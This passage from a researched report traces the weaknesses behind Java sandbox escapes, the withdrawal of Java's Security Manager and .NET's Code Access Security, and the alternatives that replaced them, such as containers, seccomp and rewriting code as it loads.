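Of these exploits, 56 aimed to run any code the attacker chose, three revealed information and two made the system unusable. Holzinger and colleagues broke each exploit into steps and grouped the steps into nine weaknesses. A single exploit could use several weaknesses.

| Weakness | What it gave the attacker | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
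| Use of restricted classes | Powerful code meant only for the library's own use | 32 (52%) |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | Access to classes that should have been out of reach | 31 (51%) |
| Definition of privileged classes | A way to give the attacker's own code every permission | 31 (51%) |
| Reflection | Access to private functions and variables | 28 (45%) |
| Confused deputies | Library code that made calls on the attacker's behalf | 22 (36%) |
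| Caller-sensitive methods | Functions that treated a call from the library as safe | 22 (36%) |
| Method handles | Another way to reach private functions and variables | 21 (34%) |
| Serialization and type confusion | Objects that broke Java's own rules | 9 (15%) |
| Privileged code execution | A way to pass any permission check | 7 (11%) |

The exploits used these weaknesses in three ways. In 31 of them (51%), the attacker gained access to a restricted class and used it to take over. Another 28 (46%) were single-step attacks that needed only one flaw. The remaining two (3%) turned off the checks by breaking the rules that keep a class's variables private.

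Single-step attacks were the hardest to prevent systematically because they relied on unrelated mistakes in different parts of Java. The restricted-class attacks had much more in common, and Holzinger and colleagues traced many of them to the library's design.

These percentages describe public exploits, which may differ from the ones attackers kept to themselves. Of the original 87 exploits, 52 came from Security Explorations, so the sample leans toward the kinds of flaws that company was good at finding.

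### Checks that stopped at the immediate caller

Some of the most useful functions for attackers were caller-sensitive methods, which behave differently depending on the code that called them directly. Many skipped the permission check if their immediate caller was part of Java's library. This was faster than walking the stack, and it saved the library's developers from writing a privilege assertion for each call.

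*Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation* (Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the danger with an imaginary library function that opens files. The function skips the permission check when library code calls it, which is safe as long as every caller in the library opens only harmless files. Later, another developer adds a convenience function, `openFileFromRoot`, which accepts a file name from any caller and passes it to the first function. The table shows what happens when an applet calls `openFileFromRoot`.

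| Frame, newest first | With ordinary stack inspection | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| `openFile` | Checks for permission | Looks at its immediate caller |
| `openFileFromRoot` | Has the permission, so the walk continues | Belongs to the library, so access succeeds |
| Applet | Lacks the permission, so access fails | The check never gets here |

The new function is a confused deputy, but its code doesn't look dangerous. It has no `doPrivileged` call to attract a reviewer's attention, and the documentation rarely mentioned such shortcuts. A developer could create a hole just by wrapping one function in another, which programmers routinely do to tidy up code.

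Java's developers knew how fragile this was. Comments in the library warned them not to reorganize certain functions. In one update of Java 7, a function that controlled access to private members of classes still relied on finding the caller it needed to check in the fourth position on the stack, even though stack inspection was supposed to have made such counting unnecessary.

By contrast, only four of the 61 exploits abused library code that explicitly asserted its privileges and then called a function the attacker had chosen. All four were specific to IBM's version of Java. Holzinger and colleagues took this as a sign that developers handle privileges more carefully when they have to ask for them, but wanted more research.

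### Restricted classes and private variables

Java's library contained restricted classes, meant for internal use, that were too powerful for applets. Some could define new code with every permission, and others could read or change memory directly. Java tried to stop untrusted code from obtaining these classes, but often did not check permissions when code used them. They therefore worked like capabilities, and any leak was dangerous because having a class was often enough to use it.

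Leaks were common because Java had many ways to access a class. Programs can load classes by name at runtime. They can also use reflection, which lets a program examine and operate classes that its developer may never have seen. Testing tools and development environments depend on reflection, but it can reach private variables, including the one that held the Security Manager, so the library had to check whether each request was legitimate. Java 7 added method handles, which had similar powers but slightly different rules, and developers had to guard both.

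In 22 of the exploits, the attacker used a confused deputy to call a caller-sensitive method and so obtained a restricted class or its functions. Holzinger and colleagues concluded that changing a handful of these methods would have stopped all 22. That was true of the exploits as written, but attackers could often replace a blocked step with another that did the same job. The researchers described this happening when vendors fixed a flaw without fixing its cause.

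Java 7 originally had four groups of restricted classes, not counting subgroups, and a later update of Java 8 had 47. Each addition put more code off limits but also gave Oracle's developers more code to keep from leaking. Holzinger and colleagues thought the library should instead protect the functions in these classes with ordinary permission checks.

### Faults beneath the permission checks

Some attacks bypassed the permission system by breaking the memory safety it depended on. In type confusion, the runtime treats an object as one type when it is really another. An attacker can use this to change a private variable, because the runtime treats the variable as a public one in the attacker's own class. The Security Manager can't block the change, because no function calls it to check permissions.

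The bytecode verifier was supposed to prevent much of this by examining bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, before the runtime executed it. In 1997, a University of Washington group tested commercial verifiers on millions of automatically altered programs and found 27 errors, according to Securing Java. Parts of the runtime were also written in unsafe languages such as C, and Gowdiak singled out the image and font code as especially prone to flaws.

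Even well-tested code could become unsafe when it was changed. *Twenty years of Escaping the Java Sandbox*, by Eauvidoum and disk noise, traces a type confusion flaw to a cleanup of code that had been in Java since version 5. In certain cases, the old code made two tests on an object's type, and the new code kept only one. Dropping the other test let code escape the sandbox completely, and the flaw remained through five releases of Java 8 before Oracle fixed it. Checking types every time a program used an object would have prevented the attack, but it would also have slowed every Java program.

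Type confusion appears in only a few of the 61 exploits, but it may have been more important in real attacks. Eauvidoum and disk noise cite a 2013 study of 120 Java vulnerabilities, in which Gorenc and Spelman found that unsafe reflection was the most common flaw but attackers exploited type confusion the most.

### The arithmetic of a large trusted library

Dean and colleagues had identified the underlying problem in 1996. A secure system should have a small, clearly defined set of parts that have to be correct, known as its trusted computing base. Java had no such set, and its security depended on code scattered through the runtime, the library and the browser. A function also had to call the Security Manager to be checked, so if its developer forgot the call, Java allowed the operation.

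As a rough estimate, if a library has n privileged methods and each is independently sound with probability p, the probability that all of them are sound is pⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows.

| Chance that each method is sound | All sound, n = 100 | All sound, n = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.0006% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 30% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 89% |

The larger n is close to Mullan and Buckley's count of the methods in Java's libraries that had to assert permissions. A library of that size would have a 95% chance of having no flaws only if no more than about one method in 23,000 were unsound. Few software teams could achieve that rate, and even fewer could prove that they had.

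The model is crude and errs in both directions. Real flaws are not independent, because developers repeat their mistakes or many functions rely on one faulty helper. If flaws cluster, the chance that a whole library is sound is higher than pⁿ, but a flawed library may be open to attack in many places. Some methods are also harder to get right than others, and some flaws are useless to an attacker.

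However, the model assumes that each method can be judged by itself, and Gowdiak emphasized that attackers could often combine several small, apparently harmless flaws to gain full privileges. The model also leaves out the verifier, the compiler and all the methods that should have checked a permission but didn't. It describes the code at a single moment, but Oracle kept adding more.

Patching flaws as people reported them had limited effect because some patches could be bypassed. In 2013 Oracle patched a serious flaw that Security Explorations had reported. In 2016 Gowdiak showed that changing four characters in the original demonstration defeated the patch. IBM had similar trouble, and one of its fixes failed twice. Gowdiak thought that the vendors often blocked the specific demonstration without understanding the cause. Security Explorations sells its skill at finding flaws, so it has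 some interest in this explanation, but the repeated bypasses are hard to explain otherwise.

### Microsoft stops promising fixes

Microsoft eventually stopped treating .NET's Code Access Security as a security boundary, which is a separation whose breaches the vendor treats as vulnerabilities and promises to fix. It said there were "too many cases" in the .NET Framework and its runtime where code could gain privileges it should not have. It gave no number or examples, so we can't compare .NET's record with Java's.

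Microsoft's *Code Access Security* says that the company will not issue security patches for any exploit that lets code escape the sandbox by elevating its privileges. This applies to every version of the .NET Framework except the one in Silverlight. Anyone who still runs hostile code in partial trust must therefore assume that the sandbox has flaws that let code escape and that they will stay unpatched.

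Holzinger and colleagues thought .NET could have the same problems with confused deputies and privileged code execution as Java, because it also used stack inspection. It did have a similar shortcut, LinkDemand, which checked only the immediate caller.

### Could the libraries have been made safe?

Some researchers thought better tools could find the flaws before attackers did. *From Stack Inspection to Access Control* (Besson, Blanc and colleagues, 2004) describes one built for .NET. A reviewer gives the tool a set of libraries and the permissions that unknown, possibly hostile code will have. The tool maps which functions can call which others and with what permissions. The reviewer can then search the map for suspicious paths, such as a way for code without file permission to reach a function that deletes files.

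Besson and colleagues ran the tool on large existing .NET libraries. They also proved the analysis correct for a simplified model of .NET that included inheritance, permissions and stack inspection. A related patent application, *Reviewing the security of trusted software components* (Fournet, Gordon and Blanc, 2005), describes using this kind of map during development to highlight calls that might be risky. A person still has to decide which of these calls are dangerous, because a trusted library is supposed to do some things that its callers cannot.

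*A Security Policy Oracle* (Srivastava, Bond and colleagues, 2011) avoided some of that judgment by comparing three versions of Java's library, written independently by Sun, the Apache Harmony project and GNU Classpath. The versions were supposed to behave identically, so if one checked a permission before a sensitive operation and another did not, at least one was wrong. In one case, Sun's code made two checks before opening a certain kind of network connection, and Harmony's made only the first.

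The comparison covered 1.7 million lines of code and took at most 20 minutes per library. It found 20 new vulnerabilities, six of them in Sun's version, and raised three false alarms. Earlier tools had analyzed some of the same code without reporting any bugs. The vulnerabilities and 11 lesser inconsistencies affected 499 of the functions that programs could call.

This is impressive, but it also shows how much reviewers had missed in 15 years of work on the library. The method cannot detect a mistake that every version shares. It also determines only whether a permission check happens, not whether the check is for the right file or address.

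In a 2017 paper, Holzinger and colleagues instead removed the shortcuts from the design. They found 35 methods in Java 8 that skipped permission checks for certain callers. They changed 32 to check every time, deleted one that was obsolete, and left two alone because changing them sent the permission check into an endless loop. Then they used a tool to put privilege assertions around nearly all of the roughly 1,400 places where the library relied on the old behavior.

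The change had no measurable effect on the speed of 12 realistic test programs, even though they called the altered methods more than 900,000 times in total. Individual calls took about 2.4 millionths of a second longer on average with the Security Manager turned on. A privilege assertion ends the stack walk early, which saves much of the time the shortcuts were meant to save. This suggests that the shortcuts had been exposing Java to a serious risk for a performance benefit that no longer existed.

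The researchers confirmed that the change would block only four of 48 exploits from Security Explorations. It did not alter the methods that use the caller's identity to load classes, which many other exploits had abused. Any confused deputies already in the library would also remain, because the tool gave them privilege assertions along with everything else. But reviewers would know where to look for them, and new ones would be harder to create by accident. Oracle's security team was considering the change when the paper came out.

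Later, *A Systematic Hardening of Java's Information Hiding* (Holzinger and Boden, 2021) strengthened the protection of private variables and functions. The modified version of Java blocked 84% of the sampled attacks that relied on reaching them, and slowed programs by less than 2% on average. Like Coker's two rules, this shows that Java's developers could have made the sandbox considerably stronger without breaking most programs. But a sandbox for hostile code also has to stop the other 16%, as well as attacks that nobody has published.

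### Was the shared process to blame?

One could accept this evidence and still defend fine-grained permissions by arguing that Sun and Microsoft's mistake was to enforce them in the same process as the restricted code. None of the nine weaknesses was an overly narrow permission. Most gave the attacker control over the enforcement code, which was possible only because that code shared the attacker's memory and class library.

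Java protected the Security Manager with types instead of separate memory, so any flaw in the type system exposed it. Had the applet run in a separate process restricted by the operating system, it would still have faced those restrictions after clearing the variable that held the Security Manager. Microsoft now recommends this kind of isolation, through virtual machines, containers or separate user accounts.

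This view is mostly right about hostile code, but it lets fine-grained permissions off too lightly. 

Detailed permissions required developers to put checks and assertions throughout the library, and each one was another chance to make a mistake. Some permissions also amounted to full trust. One was the right to create class loaders, the objects that load new code into a program, and Gowdiak found that cloud services run by Oracle and Google gave customers' code this right.

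Separate processes don't eliminate confused deputies either, as the compiler at Tymshare showed. An operating system is also a large body of trusted code, so it can also contain flaws that let code escape. But a flaw in Java's library is no longer enough by itself.

Process isolation also can't separate two components that have to stay in the same process, such as the commercial library and the server code at Tribble's employer.

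## How did the two vendors justify and carry out the removal?

Microsoft and Oracle both withdrew their permission systems in stages, but for different reasons. Microsoft first argued that restricting ordinary .NET programs did nothing for security, and later that code could escape its sandbox in too many ways. Oracle's engineers argued mainly that hardly anyone used the Security Manager and that it took too much work to maintain.

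| Date | Release | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | .NET Framework 3.5 SP1 | Programs started from a network share get full trust |
| April 2010 | .NET Framework 4 | Machine-wide policy is off by default |
| 2015 | | Microsoft warns against relying on Code Access Security as a security boundary |
| June 2016 | .NET Core 1.0 | The new version of .NET omits Code Access Security |
| November 2020 | .NET 5 | The compiler warns about leftover uses of it |
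| September 2021 | Java 17 | Java warns anyone who turns on the Security Manager |
| March 2022 | Java 18 | Programs need the user's permission to install one |
| March 2025 | Java 24 | The Security Manager is permanently disabled |
| September 2025 | Java 25 | OpenJDK deprecates 18 permission classes for removal |
| March 2026 | Java 26 | The applet interface is gone, but the Security Manager's remains |

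### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft loosened the default restrictions two years before it changed the system itself. Service Pack 1 for .NET Framework 3.5 addressed the network-share problem by changing the evidence rather than the policy. According to Microsoft's *FullTrust on the LocalIntranet*, a program started directly from a share now received "MyComputer" evidence instead of "LocalIntranet", so it matched the code group for local programs, which granted full trust by default.

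The change covered the program and any assemblies in the same folder, but not assemblies in a subfolder or on another share, or code loaded by hosts such as Internet Explorer. An administrator could reverse it with one registry setting. InfoQ's *.NET 3.5 SP1 Runs Managed Code* (2008) reported Microsoft's argument that the change opened no new security holes because Windows already let native programs run from a share.

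.NET Framework 4 went much further by turning off machine-wide policy, so policy levels and code groups no longer determined what a program could do. Microsoft stressed in both its main guide to the release and *Summary of Changes in Code Access Security* that it was ending the policy, not the whole system. Hosts could still restrict the code they loaded, and a Demand still triggered a stack walk. A configuration setting restored the old policy system, but a company's own rules carried over only if someone migrated them to the new version.

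Microsoft recommended replacing the policy with Software Restriction Policies or AppLocker, two Windows tools that apply to both native and .NET programs. These tools are simpler, but they control which programs may run, whereas Code Access Security was supposed to control what a running program could do.

Microsoft warned in 2015 that Code Access Security should not be used as a security boundary, according to Albahari (2017), a chapter written to accompany a C# textbook. The next year Microsoft released .NET Core, the first version of modern .NET, without Code Access Security.

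Modern .NET still includes many of the old classes, but they no longer do anything useful. Microsoft's *SYSLIB0003*, the guide to a compiler warning introduced in .NET 5, explains that every Demand now succeeds and that the runtime ignores attempts to deny or restrict a permission. Microsoft tells developers who used those restrictions to contact a security advisor, because their programs may have a security hole. The warning appears only when someone compiles the code, so a library compiled years ago can lose its protection without notice.

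The machinery survives in the old .NET Framework, where Microsoft no longer fixes its security flaws.

### Java's withdrawal

OpenJDK proposed deprecating the Security Manager in April 2021. Java 17 kept it fully working but added warnings. In Java 18, programs that tried to install a Security Manager while running failed unless the user had started Java with an option that allowed it. Users had been able to forbid this since Java 12, so Java 18 only changed the default. Administrators could still turn the Security Manager on at startup.

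On 26 September 2024, Mark Reinhold, Java's chief architect at Oracle, announced the proposal to disable the Security Manager, and Sean Mullan integrated the code on 12 November. If an administrator tries to turn it on in Java 24, Java prints an error and exits. Mullan and Buckley acknowledged that this could interrupt a business, but they wanted people to remove the outdated option promptly and find other protection.

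Java 24 kept the programming interface so that existing libraries would continue to run. Most libraries that supported the Security Manager contained code like this:

```
SecurityManager sm = System.getSecurityManager();
if (sm != null) {
    sm.checkPermission(permission);
}
```

The first line now always returns `null`, so the program skips the check. `doPrivileged` now just runs the code it receives. `LocalDateTime.now()` would still work if its developers left their privilege assertion in place, but the assertion no longer has any effect.

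A few libraries instead called the checking functions directly to enforce their own rules. In Java 24 those functions deny every request. Mullan and Buckley considered making them always succeed, but that would have let a program run insecurely without its maintainers knowing. Microsoft made Demand always succeed. Java's approach is safer for the few programs it affects, because maintainers are more likely to notice a broken program than a missing check.

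OpenJDK also removed features that depended on the Security Manager. One of these let a program download code from another machine during a remote call, but only when the Security Manager was enabled. OpenJDK's *Implement JEP 486* lists this and the other changes function by function.

Some programs that had never used the sandbox still had to change, because Java's login interface attached a user's identity to the same security context that stack inspection used. OpenJDK introduced replacement functions in Java 18, but Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, also had to support Java 11 and 17, which lacked them. Apache Kafka's *KIP 1006 Remove SecurityManager Support* explained that Kafka would need to support both the old and new functions.

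In Java 25, OpenJDK began phasing out the permission classes themselves, deprecating 18 for removal, including those for files and system properties. It kept AllPermission, which many developers had used to avoid writing a policy, because the JBoss and WildFly servers use it for other purposes. It also delayed deprecating the network socket permission, because the class that records where code came from still used it. Java 26 deprecated the socket permission and removed the applet interface, according to OpenJDK's *JDK 26 Release Notes*.

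The Security Manager's interface remained in Java after the applet interface was removed. Inside Java's *The Arrival of Java 27!* (2026) announced nine main enhancements on 15 September 2026, and none of them removes the Security Manager's interface. InfoQ (2026) listed six for Java 28 in August, and none of those removes it either. *Release Notes for 28* (2026), which lists changes to the development version, did not include the removal as of 21 July. Java 28 is due on 23 March 2027, and more changes could be added before then.

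OpenJDK still plans to remove the interface but has not named a release. It disabled `Thread.stop`, an unsafe function for ending a thread, in Java 20 and removed it three years later, in Java 26. The same interval would put the removal of the Security Manager's interface around Java 30, in 2028, though this estimate is weak because it relies on one precedent.

### The cost of upkeep

The Security Manager was off in nearly every Java program, but the library's developers had to write their code as though it might be on. More than 1,000 methods checked permissions, and more than 1,200 asserted them. The developers also documented what would happen if the Security Manager refused a request, in about 1,000 constructors and methods across 264 classes and 73 packages, including those for networking, databases and windows.

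There were also about 4,000 tests. Some checked that Java enforced permissions correctly or followed its specification, and others checked that old exploits no longer let an applet escape the sandbox. Mullan and Buckley expected to delete over 50,000 lines of code, including tests.

These numbers indicate how much of Java the Security Manager affected, but not how much work it caused developers. Nobody published the hours they spent on it. The line count is also a poor guide to the amount of working code, because Mullan (2024) estimated in *Integrated* that about 95% of the changes in the main patch were to tests and specifications.

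The work required by new code supports the argument better. According to Mullan and Buckley, the developers reviewed every change to the affected methods and had to design and audit each new part of the library with restricted callers in mind. Because the library kept growing, the Security Manager would have continued to create work even if nobody improved it.

Mullan and Buckley wanted to spend the time on threats that affected more people. They gave the example of deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from stored or transmitted data. An attacker can craft the data to make the program do something harmful, and Java's developers were working on a safer design. Whether this was a better use of their time depends on how many people relied on the Security Manager, and the evidence about that is uncertain.

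### How slow was the Security Manager?

OpenJDK also claimed in 2021 that the Security Manager's checks often imposed "an unacceptable performance penalty", but gave no measurements. It said this was why the Security Manager had always been off by default for programs started from the command line. Three years later, Mullan and Buckley attributed the default to the complexity of the permissions. Both reasons may have contributed, but the changed explanation makes it harder to know how much speed mattered.

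Albahari also called .NET's demands slow, especially in a loop, because they had to check the whole stack, but did not time them either. Sun's engineers, however, had found the performance of lazy checking acceptable.

The closest thing to an independent test is Holzinger and colleagues' 2017 experiment, in which the added permission checks slowed each call by an average of 2.4 millionths of a second. If a program makes n such calls per second, the share of its time that the extra checks take up is roughly

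n × 0.0000024

A program that makes 1,000 calls per second would lose about 0.24% of its time, which nobody would notice. At 100,000 calls per second it would lose 24%, which many people would find unacceptable. The time a check takes also depends on the depth of the stack and the complexity of the policy, and these calls had privilege assertions that ended the stack walk early. The experiment did not compare programs with the Security Manager on and off, so it doesn't show whether OpenJDK's claim is correct, but it suggests that the slowdown varied greatly between programs and would have been acceptable for many of them.

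Microsoft complained more broadly that Code Access Security could affect the speed and correctness of programs that did not intend to use it. The limits on inlining are one example. Until Java 24, each new Java thread kept a snapshot of its parent's security context, which could prevent the runtime from freeing memory that the program no longer needed. The resulting memory leaks were hard to trace because few developers knew about the snapshot.

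### Applets and the list of 25 dangers

OpenJDK's other main argument was that the threat had changed. In 2018, Oracle dropped the applet plug-in for browsers from its version of Java, and browsers were already abandoning such plug-ins by then. Most Java programs now run code that an organization has deliberately installed. Attackers can no longer get a victim's browser to run a hostile Java program, so they usually send malicious data, such as a crafted web request, to these programs.

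To show how badly the Security Manager fit this new situation, OpenJDK wrote that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 weaknesses in the 2020 CWE Top 25, an industry ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses. OpenJDK did not publish a breakdown, so readers cannot check the count or see which six weaknesses it thought the Security Manager could address.

The count does support the modest claim that most of the ways programs go wrong are not failures to restrict access to files or the network. For instance, as Gong had acknowledged, the Security Manager could not protect a program that passed unchecked input to a database. Developers have to fix how the program handles input, so OpenJDK built direct defenses against dangerous XML documents and serialized data.

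But the list covers software in every language. It includes errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which Java's memory safety already prevents in ordinary Java code. The Security Manager was never meant to address those errors, so counting them against it would not help much in judging whether it made Java programs safer.

"Address" is also ambiguous, because a permission system can limit the damage from a flaw without preventing the flaw itself. If an attacker tricked the Summary program into opening a file outside `/srv/reports`, a correct policy would block the read even though the flaw remained. A count of flaws that the Security Manager could prevent would not include this benefit.

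OpenJDK's preferred replacements would also do poorly on the same test. A container cannot distinguish a legitimate database command from a malicious one, but it is still worth having because it limits what an attacker can do after a break-in. The 19 problems therefore justify building other defenses as well, but they are a weak reason to prefer containers to the Security Manager.

OpenJDK's argument about speculative execution, in which a processor starts work before it knows whether the work is needed, was stronger. Flaws in speculative execution can let hostile code infer the contents of memory it is not allowed to read. The Security Manager cannot prevent this, because the code never has to call a library function that checks permissions. This weakness matters when hostile code shares a process with secrets, but much less when guarding against accidental flaws, which remained the Security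 Manager's most plausible use.

### The alternatives OpenJDK rejected

OpenJDK considered keeping the permission checks but dropping policy files, so that tools such as NetBeans could still install custom managers to watch or block particular calls. It objected that developers would have to learn a complicated security architecture just to monitor a program. Java's maintainers would also have to decide which of the hundreds of checks to keep. The check in `System.exit` clearly had users, but the check for reading system properties might not.

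OpenJDK at first intended to offer something simpler for these uses, including a new way to block `System.exit`. Its engineers designed and tested several mechanisms but had given up by 2024. Mullan and Buckley wrote that the uses were too varied and the requirements too vague, and that the library's developers would not maintain an open-ended set of interception points forever. They published a sample tool that rewrites a program's calls to `System.exit` as the program loads, and left other developers to maintain such tools.

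OpenJDK rejected improving the Security Manager as impractical. It also rejected a proposal to turn it on for everyone with AllPermission and log every check, although that might have encouraged developers to take permissions more seriously.

It did not discuss the specific improvements researchers had proposed, such as Coker and colleagues' two rules or Holzinger and colleagues' removal of the caller-based shortcuts. These might have blocked many exploits, but a project that wanted to reduce the work of maintaining the Security Manager had little reason to adopt them, because neither would have reduced that work. The second proposal would have increased it in one respect, since it added privilege assertions in nearly 1,400 places.

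The last alternative was to leave the Security Manager as it was and stop investing in it. Even then, Java's developers would have had to add checks to new features and fix any sandbox escapes. They could have avoided that work only by doing what Microsoft did with the old .NET Framework, which was to keep the sandbox but stop promising to fix it. Existing users would have avoided an abrupt change, but some might have kept relying on a sandbox that was becoming less secure.

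### Escapes and disuse

The vendors' reasons overlapped. Microsoft also complained about complexity and performance, and OpenJDK acknowledged the Security Manager's "lack of efficacy against malicious intent". But Microsoft emphasized privilege escalation, whereas OpenJDK barely mentioned Java's long record of sandbox escapes. OpenJDK could have made a strong case from that record, although applet users had been the most exposed to the escapes, and Oracle had already removed the plug-in by 2021.

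If disuse was the problem, a similar permission system that people found easy to use might be worth maintaining. If the problem was that code kept escaping its restrictions, wider use would put more people at risk, and the designers of a new system would need a stronger way to enforce permissions.

OpenJDK cited .NET's withdrawal as a sign that permission checks were "falling out of favor across the industry", so the two vendors did not decide independently. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence against the whole approach than it might seem.

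## What was lost, and what took its place?

When OpenJDK disabled the Security Manager, Java lost its only built-in way of giving two libraries in the same process different rights. OpenJDK had said from the start that it did not aim to provide a replacement. Most organizations already used containers or virtual machines, which restrict a process as a whole. Some search server developers wanted limits inside the process too, so they wrote their own code to enforce them.

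### The case for limiting each library

Peter Firmstone, who ran a small engineering company in Australia, made the fullest case for keeping the Security Manager. Most Java programs include libraries written by strangers, and he argued that these libraries should not be free to read any file on the machine or send information about its users over the network. If each library has only the rights it needs, a flaw in one exposes only what that library can reach. Without such limits, an attacker who breaks in through any library can load new code and use all the rights of the process.

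The campaign site *Discuss JEP 411* noted that a running Java program can open network connections and compile and run new code. Most applications don't need all of these abilities, but an attacker may find them useful. The Security Manager let administrators turn them off in a configuration file.

A container cannot give different permissions to libraries in the same process, so it has to allow each library every permission that any of them needs. If one library has to connect to outside servers, a spelling checker in the same process can connect to them too.

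Firmstone did not think the Security Manager was sufficient by itself, and acknowledged that Java's serialization and XML features had broken the original sandbox. But the permission checks could still limit the damage from a successful attack. This argument is more convincing for a library with an accidental bug than for a malicious one, whose author can look for a way out of the sandbox in advance.

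Firmstone also disputed that permission checks had to be slow. In *New candidate JEP*, he reported that his own replacement for Java's policy code slowed programs by less than 1%. Sean Mullan replied that he had asked Firmstone years earlier about donating the improvements to Java, but the donation had not happened. At least some of the slowness that OpenJDK complained about may therefore have come from Java's implementation rather than the design.

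### Log4Shell as a test

The Log4Shell flaw of December 2021 is a good test of this argument, because it was in a library that countless servers used and that rarely needed to contact strangers' machines. The library, Log4j, treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to look something up. An attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends the server some text that it will probably log, such as a user name, with a lookup instruction inside.
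2. Log4j follows the instruction, using Java's interface for directory services.
3. The server connects to the attacker's machine, which directs it to hostile code.
4. The server loads and runs that code.

A policy that gave Log4j no network permission would have stopped the attack at the third step. This seems to have happened in Elasticsearch. Eickstädt's bachelor's thesis, *Impacts of the Java Security Manager Removal* (2024), quotes Elastic's statement that the Security Manager protected supported versions running on Java 9 or later from code execution and information leaks through the flaw. Eickstädt attributes this protection to the permission required for network connections.

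Elasticsearch's Security Manager policy let its networking library connect to any machine, because the addresses of the other servers in a cluster can change. A container that allowed the same connections would have allowed them for the whole process, including Log4j, and so would have let the Log4j attack through. The policy could block the attack because stack inspection requires every library on the call stack to have the permission, and Log4j did not have it.

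| Step | Log4j has no network permission | All code has AllPermission | Container with open outgoing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to the attacker's machine | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run the attacker's code | Not reached | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the server's files | Not reached | Allowed | Only files inside the container |

The middle column is the typical case, if Mullan and Buckley were right that most people who turned on the Security Manager gave their code every permission. A more careful policy could also fail because of how the program was packaged. Eickstädt points out that developers who pack a program and all its libraries into one JAR file have to give all of that code the same permissions. Log4j would then have had whatever network access the application had.

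How developers produced the policy would also have mattered. Firmstone's recording tool would probably have left out the network permission, because such lookups were rare in ordinary use. IBM's static analysis covered every path through the code, so it might well have found the lookup feature and recommended the permission the attacker needed.

Eickstädt also checked open-source projects that used the Security Manager. Of the six classed as using it for sandboxing, five used Log4j, and the flaw affected none of those five. This is weak evidence that the Security Manager protected them, because there was no comparison group, only Elastic credited the Security Manager, and one of the five was NetBeans, whose developers had said they did not use it for security. The thesis's table and text also contradict each other on whether the flaw affected another project, Lucene.

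Blocking outgoing connections from the whole server, as Tijms preferred, would also have stopped the usual attack, with much less work. Per-library permissions had a clear advantage only when the program needed broad network access and the flawed library did not, as in Elasticsearch.

### Pressler's reply

Ron Pressler of Oracle had answered the general argument in a post on Inside Java in April 2021, eight months before Log4Shell. He divided sandboxes by where they check what code is doing.

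A shallow sandbox restricts which library functions sandboxed code can call. A deep sandbox allows the calls but blocks certain lower-level operations those functions perform. For example, if the function `foo` writes to a system configuration file, a shallow sandbox might forbid calls to `foo`, whereas a deep one would allow the call but might block the write.

Pressler then divided deep sandboxes into simple and path-dependent ones. A simple sandbox treats an operation the same way however the program reached it, so if two functions, `foo` and `bar`, write to the same file, it either allows both writes or blocks both. A path-dependent sandbox can block the write from `foo` and allow it from `bar`, perhaps because `bar` is known to write safely. The Security Manager was path-dependent because its decisions depended on all the code on the call stack.

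Pressler agreed that a sandbox could help protect honest code from exploits. He also thought a deep sandbox suited large applications, because someone has to analyze only a limited number of sensitive operations rather than possibly hundreds of thousands of library functions. He objected to path dependence, which makes the permissions a program needs depend on the internal workings of the program and all its libraries. Developers therefore have to work out the permissions and review them again after every update. Even a simple sandbox's policies can be hard to judge, and Pressler noted that Amazon uses formal methods, a kind of mathematical proof, to analyze its own policies.

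Basing permissions on the call path became even harder as Java programs split more of their work among threads, because developers had to pass the security context along each time a task moved to another thread. The Security Manager already worked only in a limited way on Java's shared thread pool, because setting up the right context for each task would have been too slow.

Pressler therefore recommended a simple deep sandbox for applications, either a container or a virtual machine, and monitoring that could raise an alarm about suspicious behavior. For plug-ins he recommended a shallow sandbox that offers them only a few functions. He also doubted that an application with millions of lines of its own code was any safer than its libraries, which weakens the case for restricting only the libraries.

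Firmstone and Pressler agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Firmstone wrote that most developers gave up on the Security Manager when they found how hard it was to work out the permissions, and that the most determined gave up when they saw its effect on speed. Pressler granted that it was among the most sophisticated sandboxes in existence. They disagreed about whether better tools could make it usable, and whether Java should keep supporting it for the few people who already used it well. Firmstone's experience shows that an expert could write good policies and keep them working for years. But Pressler was asking what would protect the average Java program, and the fact that so few developers used the Security Manager supports his position on that question.

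### Containers, virtual machines and seccomp

Mullan and Buckley wanted people to sandbox Java programs the same way as any other program, with tools outside Java. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system on simulated hardware. A container shares the host's operating system but has its own view of the files and network. Seccomp, a Linux feature, filters the requests a process makes to the operating system and can, for example, stop it from starting other programs.

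The Summary program needed seven permissions when its logger lacked privilege assertions. An administrator could instead run it in a container that can read `/srv/reports` and write to the log directory but has no network access. These limits would cover native code and would rarely need to change when the logger was updated. But Summary's main code could erase the logs, which a Java policy could have prevented if the logger had asserted its own permissions.

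Seccomp is coarser because it can block an entire kind of request but cannot tell one file name from another. Elasticsearch used it as a second layer that stopped the server from starting programs even if the Security Manager failed. OpenSearch, a search server that began as a copy of Elasticsearch, still installs seccomp filters in version 3.0. In *New install of OpenSearch 3.0 won't start on cluster* (2025), a user reported that the server refused to start when it could not install them, though a setting turned them off.

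These tools also vary between operating systems. In 2026, the developers of Apache Solr, another search server, drafted a proposal for their own in-process sandbox. They rejected relying only on operating-system tools such as seccomp because those would not protect people running Solr on Windows or macOS.

### Rewriting code as it loads

Developers who had used the Security Manager only to block `System.exit` needed a much smaller tool. Mullan and Buckley published a sample Java agent, a program that can change an application's code as it runs. It starts before the application and registers a function that receives each class as Java loads it. In every class except Java's own, the function replaces each bytecode call to `System.exit` with an instruction that raises an error reading "System.exit not allowed".

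The tool needs no policy, permission check or stack walk, because the forbidden call is no longer in the program. However, it looks only for direct calls to `System.exit`, so it would miss a program that ends the process by calling `Runtime.exit` or by calling `System.exit` through reflection. That is acceptable for catching a careless plug-in but not for stopping a hostile one.

Pressler's suggested sandbox for plug-ins uses the same technique more broadly. A custom class loader blocks the plug-in from loading some classes. It also rewrites the plug-in's own code to replace calls to other dangerous functions with calls to stand-ins, which can raise an error or accept only certain inputs. For example, a stand-in might open only files in the plug-in's own directory.

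### Elasticsearch's entitlements

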